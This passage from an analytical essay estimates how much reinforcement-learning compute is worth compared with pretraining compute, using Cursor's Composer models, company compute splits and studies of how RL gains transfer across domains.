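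To turn that into an exchange rate, we need to know how fast these scores rise with pretraining, and nobody has published that for Cursor's base model. As an illustration, if the S-curve steepness is 0.5, the value used earlier for other benchmarks, the 20-fold increase in RL gave the same gain as 1.7 to 2.1 times as much pretraining, and the slope ratio is between 4 and 6. If the steepness is between 0.4 and 0.6, the ratio is between 3 and 7.

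Suppose post-training compute ended up equal to pretraining compute and nearly all of it was RL. RL then grew from 5% of pretraining compute to 100%, so Cursor added RL compute equal to 95% of pretraining. Getting the same gain from pretraining would have taken 70% to 110% more pretraining compute. On average, each added RL FLOP therefore improved the model about as much as one added pretraining FLOP, even though RL's slope was four to six times flatter. By the formula for the marginal rate, the last RL FLOP improved it only a sixth to a quarter as much as a pretraining FLOP.

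These figures are rough, because the steepness is borrowed from elsewhere and "20 times further" may refer to something other than FLOP. Cursor also trained Composer 1.5 to write thinking tokens before acting and to summarise its work when it runs out of context, so part of the gain probably comes from extra inference. At equal answer length, RL's slope would be flatter still. However, this comparison uses the same base model with much more RL, which isn't certain for the comparison of o1 with o3.

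### Composer 2 and Composer 2.5

For Composer 2, released in March 2026, Cursor added a stage of continued pretraining, mostly on code, between the Kimi base and RL. To test whether this helped, Cursor ran a smaller experiment on three copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The copies received small, medium and large amounts of continued pretraining, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, followed by the same short fine-tuning and an identical RL run. Copies with a lower loss on Cursor's own code reached higher rewards after RL.

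This repeats the chess result on a model that people might use. The experiment has only three data points, though, and every copy of the model got the same RL. It therefore shows that pretraining on relevant text makes RL more productive, but not how much more RL would make up for less of that pretraining.

Composer 2's chance of solving a task at least once in several attempts rose during RL along with its average score, whereas the chess models' pass@16 curves were nearly flat. Cursor takes the rise as a sign that RL was adding solutions the model couldn't reach before. If so, some of RL's value on long coding tasks comes from skills that more pretraining might not supply, and a single slope ratio can't capture that value.

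After a developer discovered that Cursor had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, Cursor vice president Lee Robinson said that roughly a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much compute as the base.

Using four times as much compute in total should improve a model at least as much as four times the pretraining would. With the same borrowed steepness of 0.5, Composer 2's improvement over Kimi K2.5 matches the gain expected from about eight times the pretraining on CursorBench, three times on Terminal-Bench and two times on SWE-bench Multilingual. If we use Moonshot's own SWE-bench score for Kimi (73.0%) instead of Cursor's lower one, the SWE-bench gain almost disappears. By this rough test, the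 extra training beat more pretraining only on CursorBench, the benchmark that most resembles the training tasks.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes 85% of the model's compute to "additional training and RL". That figure includes an undisclosed amount of continued pretraining, so RL's share is below 85%. A share of the full 85% would imply a slope ratio of about 0.2. If continued pretraining took half of the 85%, Cursor split its own compute evenly between continued pretraining and RL.

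Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi checkpoint as Composer 2, so the two percentages are comparable. Cursor's own compute nearly doubled, from about 3 times the base model's to 5.7 times. Scores rose by 7.6 points on Terminal-Bench, 6.1 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 11 on a harder version of CursorBench. Taken at face value, these gains amount to 22 to 40 points per tenfold increase in compute, several times the slope for Composer 1.5.

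Better tasks and feedback presumably explain most of the improvement in points per FLOP, since RL itself can't suddenly have become that much more efficient. Cursor explains that the model was getting most of its training problems right, so the company created harder ones during the run and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. It also began inserting short written hints exactly where an attempt had gone wrong, so the model no longer had to learn from one reward at the end of hundreds of thousands of tokens. The slope of a line through the two models would therefore mostly reflect these changes rather than the return to compute.

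### Parity at other companies

Other developers published a good deal about RL in 2026, but little that establishes its share of training compute. *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026), from xAI's successor SpaceXAI, describes RL on hundreds of thousands of tasks across tens of thousands of GPUs, with single attempts that can run for many hours. The company doesn't say how it divided compute between pretraining and RL.

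Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives enough detail to estimate how much RL would match the compute used before it. The model uses about 35 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33.5 trillion tokens before RL, which took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, RL would have to process 25 trillion tokens to match that. Microsoft AI reports steady, log-linear gains over "many thousands of steps". If RL ran for 5,000 steps, parity would require about 250,000 attempts per step at 20,000 tokens each, or 5,000 at a million tokens each. The longest open runs used a few thousand attempts per step at most.

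Long agentic tasks are therefore the easiest way to spend as much on RL as on pretraining. They also make that spending harder to interpret, because a company can reach parity either by giving the model far more practice or by making each attempt 50 times as long.

### What a company's spending implies

The slope ratio at the best split equals P/R, so if a company divides its budget evenly and that is the best split, its slope ratio should be near 1. This argument is appealing because the companies have run experiments that outsiders can't see. If xAI chose an even split based on such experiments, Ord's ratio of 3 looks too pessimistic.

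The argument weakens if good text is scarce. A developer that runs out of it has to stop pretraining even though another FLOP on fresh text would improve the model more than another FLOP of RL. In the logarithmic model, a/P is then still larger than b/R, so k is larger than P/R. An even split would show only that k is at least 1, and it could be 3 or 10.

RL may also earn its share by teaching things that pretraining can't. Suppose those skills add c log R to the value of the model, on top of the b log R for skills that both stages improve. The best split is now

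P/R = a / (b + c)

An even split means a = b + c. If the RL-only skills are worth twice as much as RL's contribution to the shared ones, then c = 2b, a = 3b, and the slope ratio on the shared skills is 3, the same as Ord's figure. So a company could accept all of Ord's claims about exam scores and still sensibly spend half of its compute on RL.

Cursor's split tells us less than xAI's, because Cursor didn't pay for Kimi's pretraining. Moonshot, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), said that Cursor used the model through an authorised commercial partnership, so Cursor may have paid something for access. But the pretraining compute was already spent, and Cursor couldn't have saved any of it by doing less. Such a company should keep adding RL until the next FLOP costs more than the improvement is worth. If a unit of gain is worth V dollars and a FLOP costs c′ dollars, it stops at

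R = V × b / c′

This doesn't involve a or P. A company with valuable customers will run more RL on the same base model than one without them, so the ratio of its RL compute to another company's pretraining compute is not evidence about k. The meaningful choice is how Cursor divides compute between RL and continued pretraining, and it hasn't published that split.

When Cursor released Composer 2.5, it announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute. Cursor had already put several times the base model's compute into additional training, and it evidently thought a better base was worth paying for. That fits the open studies, in which a fixed base model limits what RL can achieve. But Cursor may equally have chosen to train a new model because a partner with a million GPUs had become available. The partner later bought the company,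 and Cursor (2026) announced in August that it had become part of SpaceX.

Whether compute is measured in FLOP or GPU-hours matters here as much as it did for Grok 4. Companies seem to decide by GPU time. For example, Microsoft AI kept its own network design over one that was 3% more efficient in FLOP but needed about 22% more time for the same result. If xAI's two stages used equal FLOP, and RL took two to seven times as many GPU-hours, the implied slope ratio is between 0.14 and 0.5 rather than 1. That would mean RL scales far better than pretraining, which none of the other evidence supports for pass@1 on ordinary benchmarks. Either the chart is in GPU-hours, or xAI wasn't at the best split for shared skills.

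Epoch AI points out that companies use most of their research compute on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release, rather than on the final training runs of released models. If RL needs more trial runs than pretraining does to find tasks and rewards that work, its share of total compute is higher than its share of the final run. The best share for RL also changes with the size of the compute budget, both in the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues and in the simplified model of Patel and colleagues, so even a split that was optimal in 2025 may not be optimal for a run ten times larger.

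### How the forecasts have held up

Josh You's forecast date was, if anything, too late, since xAI said two months after the forecast that it was running RL at pretraining scale. It is harder to check whether RL growth then slowed to the pace of total compute, because the largest developers don't publish their RL compute. Cursor's models fit the pattern. Its RL compute increased 20-fold while RL was still catching up with pretraining, and its own training compute less than doubled between Composer 2 and 2.5. But Cursor is only one company, its position is unusual, and it changed base models in between.

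Scores have kept rising since Grok 4, which so far contradicts any prediction that capabilities would flatten out soon after it. Cursor lists OpenAI's own Terminal-Bench results as 62.2% for GPT-5.2 and 75.1% for GPT-5.4, and its page for Composer 2.5 lists GPT-5.5 at 82.7%.

Josh You allowed that progress might continue after compute growth slowed, because better data and algorithms might have caused most of it. Ord forecast only that RL scaling would stop being cheap, and the arithmetic behind that forecast still holds, however good the models are.

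Ord also expected later gains to come mainly from longer reasoning, with companies losing the ability to turn training compute into intelligence. Grok 4.5's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly all improvement has to come from more tokens. SpaceXAI reports that the model used about 16,000 output tokens per task on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems, while Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at its highest setting used about 67,000. Grok 4.5 scored lower, 64.7% against 69.2%, so this isn't a saving at equal performance, but it is still a strong result for so little reasoning.

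This doesn't imply that RL scales better than Ord thought. SemiAnalysis argues that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains came from post-training and RL alone. Epoch AI doubts that o3 used that base. Even if SemiAnalysis is right about the base model, "post-training and RL" includes new tasks, new methods and longer answers as well as more FLOP. The Composer 2.5 figures show how much the changes other than FLOP can contribute.

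Pretraining has been improving at the same time. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* reports that the company's recipe matches the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the FLOP, and is over ten times as efficient as the recipes for the leading open models. With a slope ratio of 3, a tenfold gain in pretraining efficiency is equivalent to a thousandfold increase in RL compute. If a developer made such a gain while scaling up RL, its scores would climb quickly, and an outsider looking only at the scores could easily attribute the improvement to RL.

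## Gains outside the trained domains

Most exchange rates so far come from mathematics, coding or chess, and the models had usually been trained on the same kind of problem. A developer of a general-purpose model also cares about other areas, such as medical questions, planning and conversation. More pretraining tends to improve all these areas a little. If RL improves a few areas a lot and the rest hardly at all, a rate measured on mathematics or code overstates the overall value of RL.

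### Adding up the gains

The value of some extra training is a weighted sum of the gains it brings:

value = w₁ × g₁ + w₂ × g₂ + … + wₙ × gₙ

Each g is the gain in one domain, and each w is that domain's importance, with the weights adding up to 1. Suppose more pretraining adds p points in every domain, while the same compute used for RL adds r points in the domain it trains on and t × r points in each of the others. The transfer coefficient, t, is 1 if the whole gain carries over, 0 if none of it does, and negative if RL makes the other domains worse. If the trained domain has weight w, then

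value of pretraining = p

value of RL = r × (w + (1 − w) × t)

Suppose there are ten equally important domains and RL trains only on coding. RL adds 10 points in coding and 2 in each of the other nine, so t is 0.2. The same compute spent on pretraining adds 5 points in every domain. RL's gain is twice pretraining's on coding, but its average gain over all ten domains is only (10 + 9 × 2) / 10 = 2.8 points, compared with 5 for pretraining. A test on coding alone would overstate RL's relative value by a factor of about 3.6.

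RL breaks even when

t = (p/r − w) / (1 − w)

which is 0.44 here. RL on coding would have to add 4.4 points in each of the other nine domains to match pretraining.

If coding instead gets 70% of the weight and the other nine split the remaining 30% equally, RL is worth 10 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 7.6 points, more than pretraining. RL would still be ahead if none of its coding gain carried over, and pretraining would catch up only if RL lowered each of the other nine scores by almost 7 points. With t at 0.2, RL is ahead whenever coding has more than 37.5% of the weight.

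The slope ratio changes in the same way. If pretraining's slope is the same in every domain, the overall slope ratio is the coding slope ratio divided by w + (1 − w) × t. The last two columns of the table assume a slope ratio of 3 for coding, which gives a best RL share of 25%.

| Weight on coding | Transfer coefficient | Value of RL | Value of pretraining | Slope ratio on the whole | Best RL share |
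|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 2.8 | 5 | 10.7 | 9% |
| 10% | 0.44 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 14% |
| 70% | 0.2 | 7.6 | 5 | 3.9 | 20% |
| 70% | 0 | 7 | 5 | 4.3 | 19% |

The sum is crude because it treats a point as worth the same on every benchmark. It also assumes that pretraining's gains are even, but whether they are depends on the pretraining text, as Qi and colleagues found when they compared web text with maths text.

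### Benchmarks that barely moved

Epoch AI compared the average scores of reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts on the benchmarks in its hub. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks and rose by more than 5 points on most of the others. Reasoning models gained little on GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative fiction. OpenAI also reportedly found that o1-preview improved little on personal writing and editing.

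The comparison includes the effect of longer answers, and the companies may have trained on many domains, so these gains are weaker evidence of broad transfer than they appear. Epoch AI also warns of selection bias, because benchmarks mostly consist of closed questions with checkable answers, which suit reasoning models best. The share of real work that gained nothing is therefore probably higher than 10%.

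RL on a single subject can transfer much less well to other subjects. Tan and colleagues trained their Qwen2.5 models on mathematics alone, and scores rose steadily on held-out maths tests, from grade-school problems to the AIME. Scores stayed almost flat on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and on SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions from many disciplines. The larger models got worse at Zebra Puzzles, which require combining clues to work out who lives in which house.

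The same experiments gave a slope ratio of 3.4 to 4.4 on mathematics. On HumanEval, RL's slope was close to zero, so the ratio there has no useful upper limit.

### How much of a mathematics gain carries over

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, used RL to train the 14-billion-parameter base model Qwen3-14B on maths problems alone. They then tested it on twelve benchmarks in three groups. Scores rose by an average of 26 points on mathematics, 21 on other reasoning tasks, and 8 on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. The transfer coefficients are therefore about 0.8 and 0.3. (The paper gives the trained model's average on other reasoning as 60.0, but the four scores behind it average 51.)

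Most of the 0.8 comes from one benchmark, ACPBench, a set of planning problems on which the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the same base model and got 54.3% before any RL, so the 10.7% probably reflects the prompt or the answer format more than an inability to plan. They measured a gain of 12 points after their own RL. Using that gain instead of the original one lowers the coefficient for other reasoning to about 0.4.

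Their own experiment gives lower coefficients. They trained Qwen3-14B for 200 steps on 48,000 problems from Huan and colleagues' collection and tested it on 18 benchmarks. Scores rose by an average of 12 points on mathematics, but by under 3 on coding and under 3 on knowledge and planning. Among six more general tests, the score on CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, rose from 11.8% to 53.6%, another large gain from a suspiciously low starting score. Scores on the other five fell by an average of 3 points, and two of those tests measure whether the model refuses harmful requests.

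Google's Gemma 3, which was already instruction-tuned, gained only 2 points on mathematics from training on the same problems. Its average score on knowledge and planning fell slightly.

The best evidence for broad transfer comes from a smaller model. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 5,000 competition maths problems. Its HumanEval score rose from 58.5% to 82.9%, and its score on MBPP, another set of short programming tasks, rose from 44.1% to 61.1%. Scores on the four maths tests rose by an average of only 7 points, so the average coding gain was almost three times as large.

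| Study and model | Gain on mathematics | Tested on | Gain there | Transfer coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | 26.2 | other reasoning | 20.8 | 0.8 |
| Cheng, Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | 12.1 | coding | 2.8 | 0.23 |
| Cheng, Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | 12.1 | knowledge and planning | 2.7 | 0.23 |
| Cheng, Huang and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B | 2.2 | coding | 0.4 | 0.18 |
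| Cheng, Huang and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B | 2.2 | knowledge and planning | −0.4 | −0.17 |
| Yin and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 7.4 | coding | 20.7 | 2.8 |

Some of the coding gain in the last row may come from a base model learning the expected answer format. For mathematics, Yin and colleagues have good evidence against that explanation. On MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, formatting errors fell only from 1.8% to 0.6%, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6%. HumanEval is also much easier than the contest problems that Cheng, Huang and colleagues used, and easier tasks seem to benefit more from training in other domains.

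Poor transfer also occurs without RL. When Huan and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model to imitate a stronger model's solutions to the maths problems, its average score on tasks that need little reasoning fell from 45.7% to 21.1%. Pretraining uses the same next-token objective as imitation, but it helps broadly because its text covers so many subjects. It would probably lose that advantage if a developer restricted the text to one subject.

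### Why transfer may fall as RL continues

Yin and colleagues found that most of the gain on mathematics and coding appeared after training on only 1,000 prompts. Their full runs took about three hours on eight GPUs. The broad gains may therefore come early and take very little compute. A company that already uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining made those gains long ago, and needs to know how much of any further gain will carry over to untrained domains.

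*Breaking Barriers* (2025) reports a model's scores every 100 steps during RL training on mathematics. After the first 100 steps, the model had gained 1.7 points on mathematics and lost 0.3 in other domains. Over the rest of the first pass through the data, both the gain and the loss grew, then levelled off. The changes were small, but in this run the extra RL lowered scores in the other domains.

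Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted lines of score against the logarithm of GPU-hours. Each tenfold increase in maths RL compute added about 13 points on the 2024 AIME, 10 on ACPBench, which tests planning, and 3 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems. If pretraining improved AIME and LiveCodeBench scores equally, the ratio of pretraining slope to RL slope would be 4.4 times as high for LiveCodeBench as for the AIME. When the researchers continued training to nearly twice the compute, the earlier lines and curves still predicted the maths scores well but were less reliable for coding and planning.

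Their explanation is that RL changes which strategies a model prefers. Across 16 answers to each of 240 questions, the base model used an average of 3.2 different strategies per question, and the RL-trained model used 2.7. RL makes the strategies that worked on the training problems more likely, and the model carries this preference over to similar problems. Its score rises if those strategies also work on the new problem and falls if they displace ones that would have worked. *Gym-V* (2026), which tests transfer between visual tasks and games, explains its worst results in much the same way, suggesting that training can instil a default strategy that is wrong for the new task.

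A training recipe that improves maths scores faster can transfer less to other domains. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on either their full set of maths problems or only the harder ones. The model trained on the harder problems scored higher on the AIME (21.7% compared with 15.8%) but lower on HumanEval (73.1% compared with 82.3%). A developer who chose between the sets by maths score would therefore measure a better exchange rate but get a model that is worse at coding. Tan and colleagues took their training problems from the harder set, which may partly explain why their HumanEval scores hardly changed.

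### Domains that need their own training

Cheng, Hao and colleagues built Guru, a collection of checkable problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program will do) and reading tables. They trained a separate copy of a Qwen2.5 model for each domain, using 3,000 problems from that domain, and tested every copy on all six. The copies improved at mathematics, coding and science even when trained on another domain, but they improved at logic, simulation or tables only when trained on that same domain.

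They attribute this to pretraining, which had covered maths, coding and science so heavily that almost any RL could bring those skills out. This is plausible, and it would make the usual benchmarks a biased sample, because studies of transfer often test on coding and science, two of the domains where gains from maths training are most likely to appear.

Gains also depend on the direction of transfer. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives bounds on accuracy for each pairing of four domains. Training on mathematics improved the bound for every other domain, while training on database queries lowered the bound for mathematics by 4 points. A coefficient measured from mathematics may be too high for other subjects.

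Transfer is weakest for agents, models that act over many turns. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models in one of five simulated environments, including an online shop, a household and a crafting game, and tested them in all five. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average gain was 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 in the others, a transfer coefficient of 0.08. Training in one environment, a grid world called BabyAI, lowered the model's score in the shop from 29% to 10%.

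Gains transfer easily within a single environment. Training only on the shop's easy tasks raised the score on its hard tasks from 17% to 78%. The coefficient therefore depends on how broadly one defines a domain, and transfer will look excellent if easy and hard shopping tasks count as separate domains.

The results also provide a rough real example of the worked case. Before RL, the 7-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 3-billion one in all five environments, by 5 to 19 points and by 11.7 on average. RL in a single environment raised the smaller model's average over all five by 12.8 points, enough to overtake the larger model, and about four-fifths of that gain came from the environment it trained in. If the other environments are typical, RL would raise the average over ten environments by only 8 points and the larger model would score higher, so a longer list of domains can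 reverse the result. The comparison doesn't give an exchange rate, because RL on the smaller model almost certainly took far less compute than pretraining a larger one.

### Training on many domains at once

A defender of RL can reply that developers can add more training domains, such as coding, then spreadsheets, then customer service. Each new domain then gets the full gain from direct training instead of the partial gain that transfers from other domains.

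Under the logarithmic model, this is a strong reply. If RL compute is split equally among all ten domains, multiplying the total by ten also multiplies each domain's share by ten, so the average score rises as fast as it would in a single domain. The slope ratio for the average score therefore returns to 3, even if nothing transfers between domains. Splitting the compute shifts RL's curve to the right by a factor of ten but doesn't flatten it.

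Whether dividing RL compute among many domains beats pretraining depends on how much RL has already been scaled up. In the worked example, suppose the 10-point gain on coding came from a 1,000-fold increase in RL compute, or 3.3 points per tenfold increase. Dividing that compute equally among ten domains gives each a 100-fold increase and a gain of 6.7 points, compared with 5 from pretraining. If the 10 points came from a 100-fold increase, dividing the compute gives each domain 5 points, the same as pretraining. If they came from a tenfold increase, dividing the compute gives no gain in any domain. Larger RL budgets therefore favour training on more domains, and a comparison based on one domain becomes less relevant as they grow.

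The evidence so far mostly supports mixing domains in training. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that one model trained on all six domains matched or beat the single-domain models in most cases, although it had six times as many problems to learn from. Cheng, Huang and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to their maths set and kept the same number of steps and attempts. The average coding gain doubled to 5.5 points, and the maths gain grew from 12 points to 19. Xi and colleagues found that models trained in one environment after another forgot little of what they had learned in the earlier ones. Muse Spark's performance on held-out tasks also rose smoothly, though Meta didn't say how different those tasks were from the training tasks.

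Mixing prompts from different domains can also improve performance on tasks with no checkable answers. Yin and colleagues replaced half of the maths prompts in one run with chat prompts and scored all the answers with a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The score on MATH500 stayed at about 79%, while the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, rose from 34% to 54%. Training on chat prompts alone raised the win rate to 61%. Another team's model, trained on 46 times as many prompts with a checker that only verifies final answers, won 30%. However, another language model judged these contests, and it may favour the same kinds of answers as the reward model.

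### Skills that more pretraining might not teach

No exchange rate exists for a skill that only RL can teach, and carrying out long sequences of actions is the most likely example. Existing text seldom shows someone trying a command, reading the error and trying again, and it can't show a model the consequences of its own mistakes. If such skills make up much of what the next generation of models is used for, a rate measured on exam questions understates the value of RL compute.

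Xi and colleagues' household environment fits this description. Before RL, the 3-billion-parameter model completed 13% of tasks and the 7-billion-parameter model completed 27%. RL raised the smaller model to 92%. Doubling model size again would have to help far more than the step from 3 to 7 billion parameters did to come close to 92%.

Zebra Puzzles are a cleaner test of whether RL on other tasks can teach the skill. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on the whole Guru collection scored 39%, with partial credit. Other teams trained three models from the same base on mathematics or science, and these scored 1% or less. The Guru models also solved puzzles that their base models had failed to solve in many attempts, so RL did more than increase the frequency of answers the base models already gave.

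These results show that general training and RL on other subjects don't teach the skill. Pretraining still might, since none of the experiments pretrained a model on thousands of worked Zebra Puzzles or household transcripts. Pretraining data could also include text written by a stronger model, like the solutions Nvidia and Microsoft used for fine-tuning. But some RL run has to produce that text first, so the argument for RL still partly holds at the frontier.

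Higher scores when a model gets many attempts at each problem are also weaker evidence of new skills than they appear. Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested BoxNet, a planning task that their base model rarely solved. After maths RL, the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%, and adding coding problems to the training raised it to 67%. The researchers prove that such an increase can come from making rare existing strategies more common. On the 2024 AIME, the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90% to 83%.

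### What buyers pay for

Equal weights are hard to justify for a business. If most of a company's revenue comes from programmers, coding should get most of the weight, so the example with 70% on coding fits the company better than the one with 10%. For a coding-only model like Composer, the weight on coding is close to 1 and transfer to other domains hardly matters. Epoch AI expects developers to keep focusing on mathematics and programming, partly because programming is economically valuable.

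A weighted sum can overrate a specialist model, however, because skills depend on one another. A coding agent also has to follow instructions and call tools correctly. In the Qwen experiment of Cheng, Huang and colleagues, maths RL lowered the score for following instructions from 66% to 60% and the score for tool use from 31% to 23%. Adding coding problems to the RL lowered both scores further. If a product fails whenever either skill fails, a sum that gives these skills small weights understates the harm from such losses.

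### The cost of building environments

Every new domain needs problems, a way to check the answers and usually some software for the model to act in. A count of training FLOP includes none of this. Cheng, Hao and colleagues started with 685,000 problems and kept 92,000. They kept about a third of the mathematics problems but only 3,600 of the 232,000 science problems, because science answers were harder to check and the team set a stricter standard for them. Checking code required programs that run it against tests, and checking science answers required a separate neural network to judge whether they matched the reference.

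A published figure for RL compute would normally leave out the compute used to filter training problems. Two models each attempted about 210,000 candidate problems 16 times to find those of suitable difficulty, for a total of 6.7 million attempts. Training the 7-billion-parameter model for three passes over the final set took about 4.4 million attempts. An attempt takes less compute in filtering than in training because no update follows.

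The cost of building environments lowers the average rate more than the marginal one. If the environments cost as much as the RL compute, the average rate per dollar is half the rate calculated from compute alone. Once they are built, more RL in them adds no building cost until the model runs out of useful problems. A company can also reuse them for its next model, but it must pay for most of its pretraining compute again. Pretraining also has costs beyond compute, for collecting and cleaning text, but a single collection serves every domain.

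The plan to add domains one by one is limited because a new environment costs roughly the same whether its domain has 20% of the weight or 0.1%. Companies will therefore build environments for software and finance long before they build one for restoring old clocks. In small domains, models will have to rely on pretraining and on whatever transfers from RL elsewhere.
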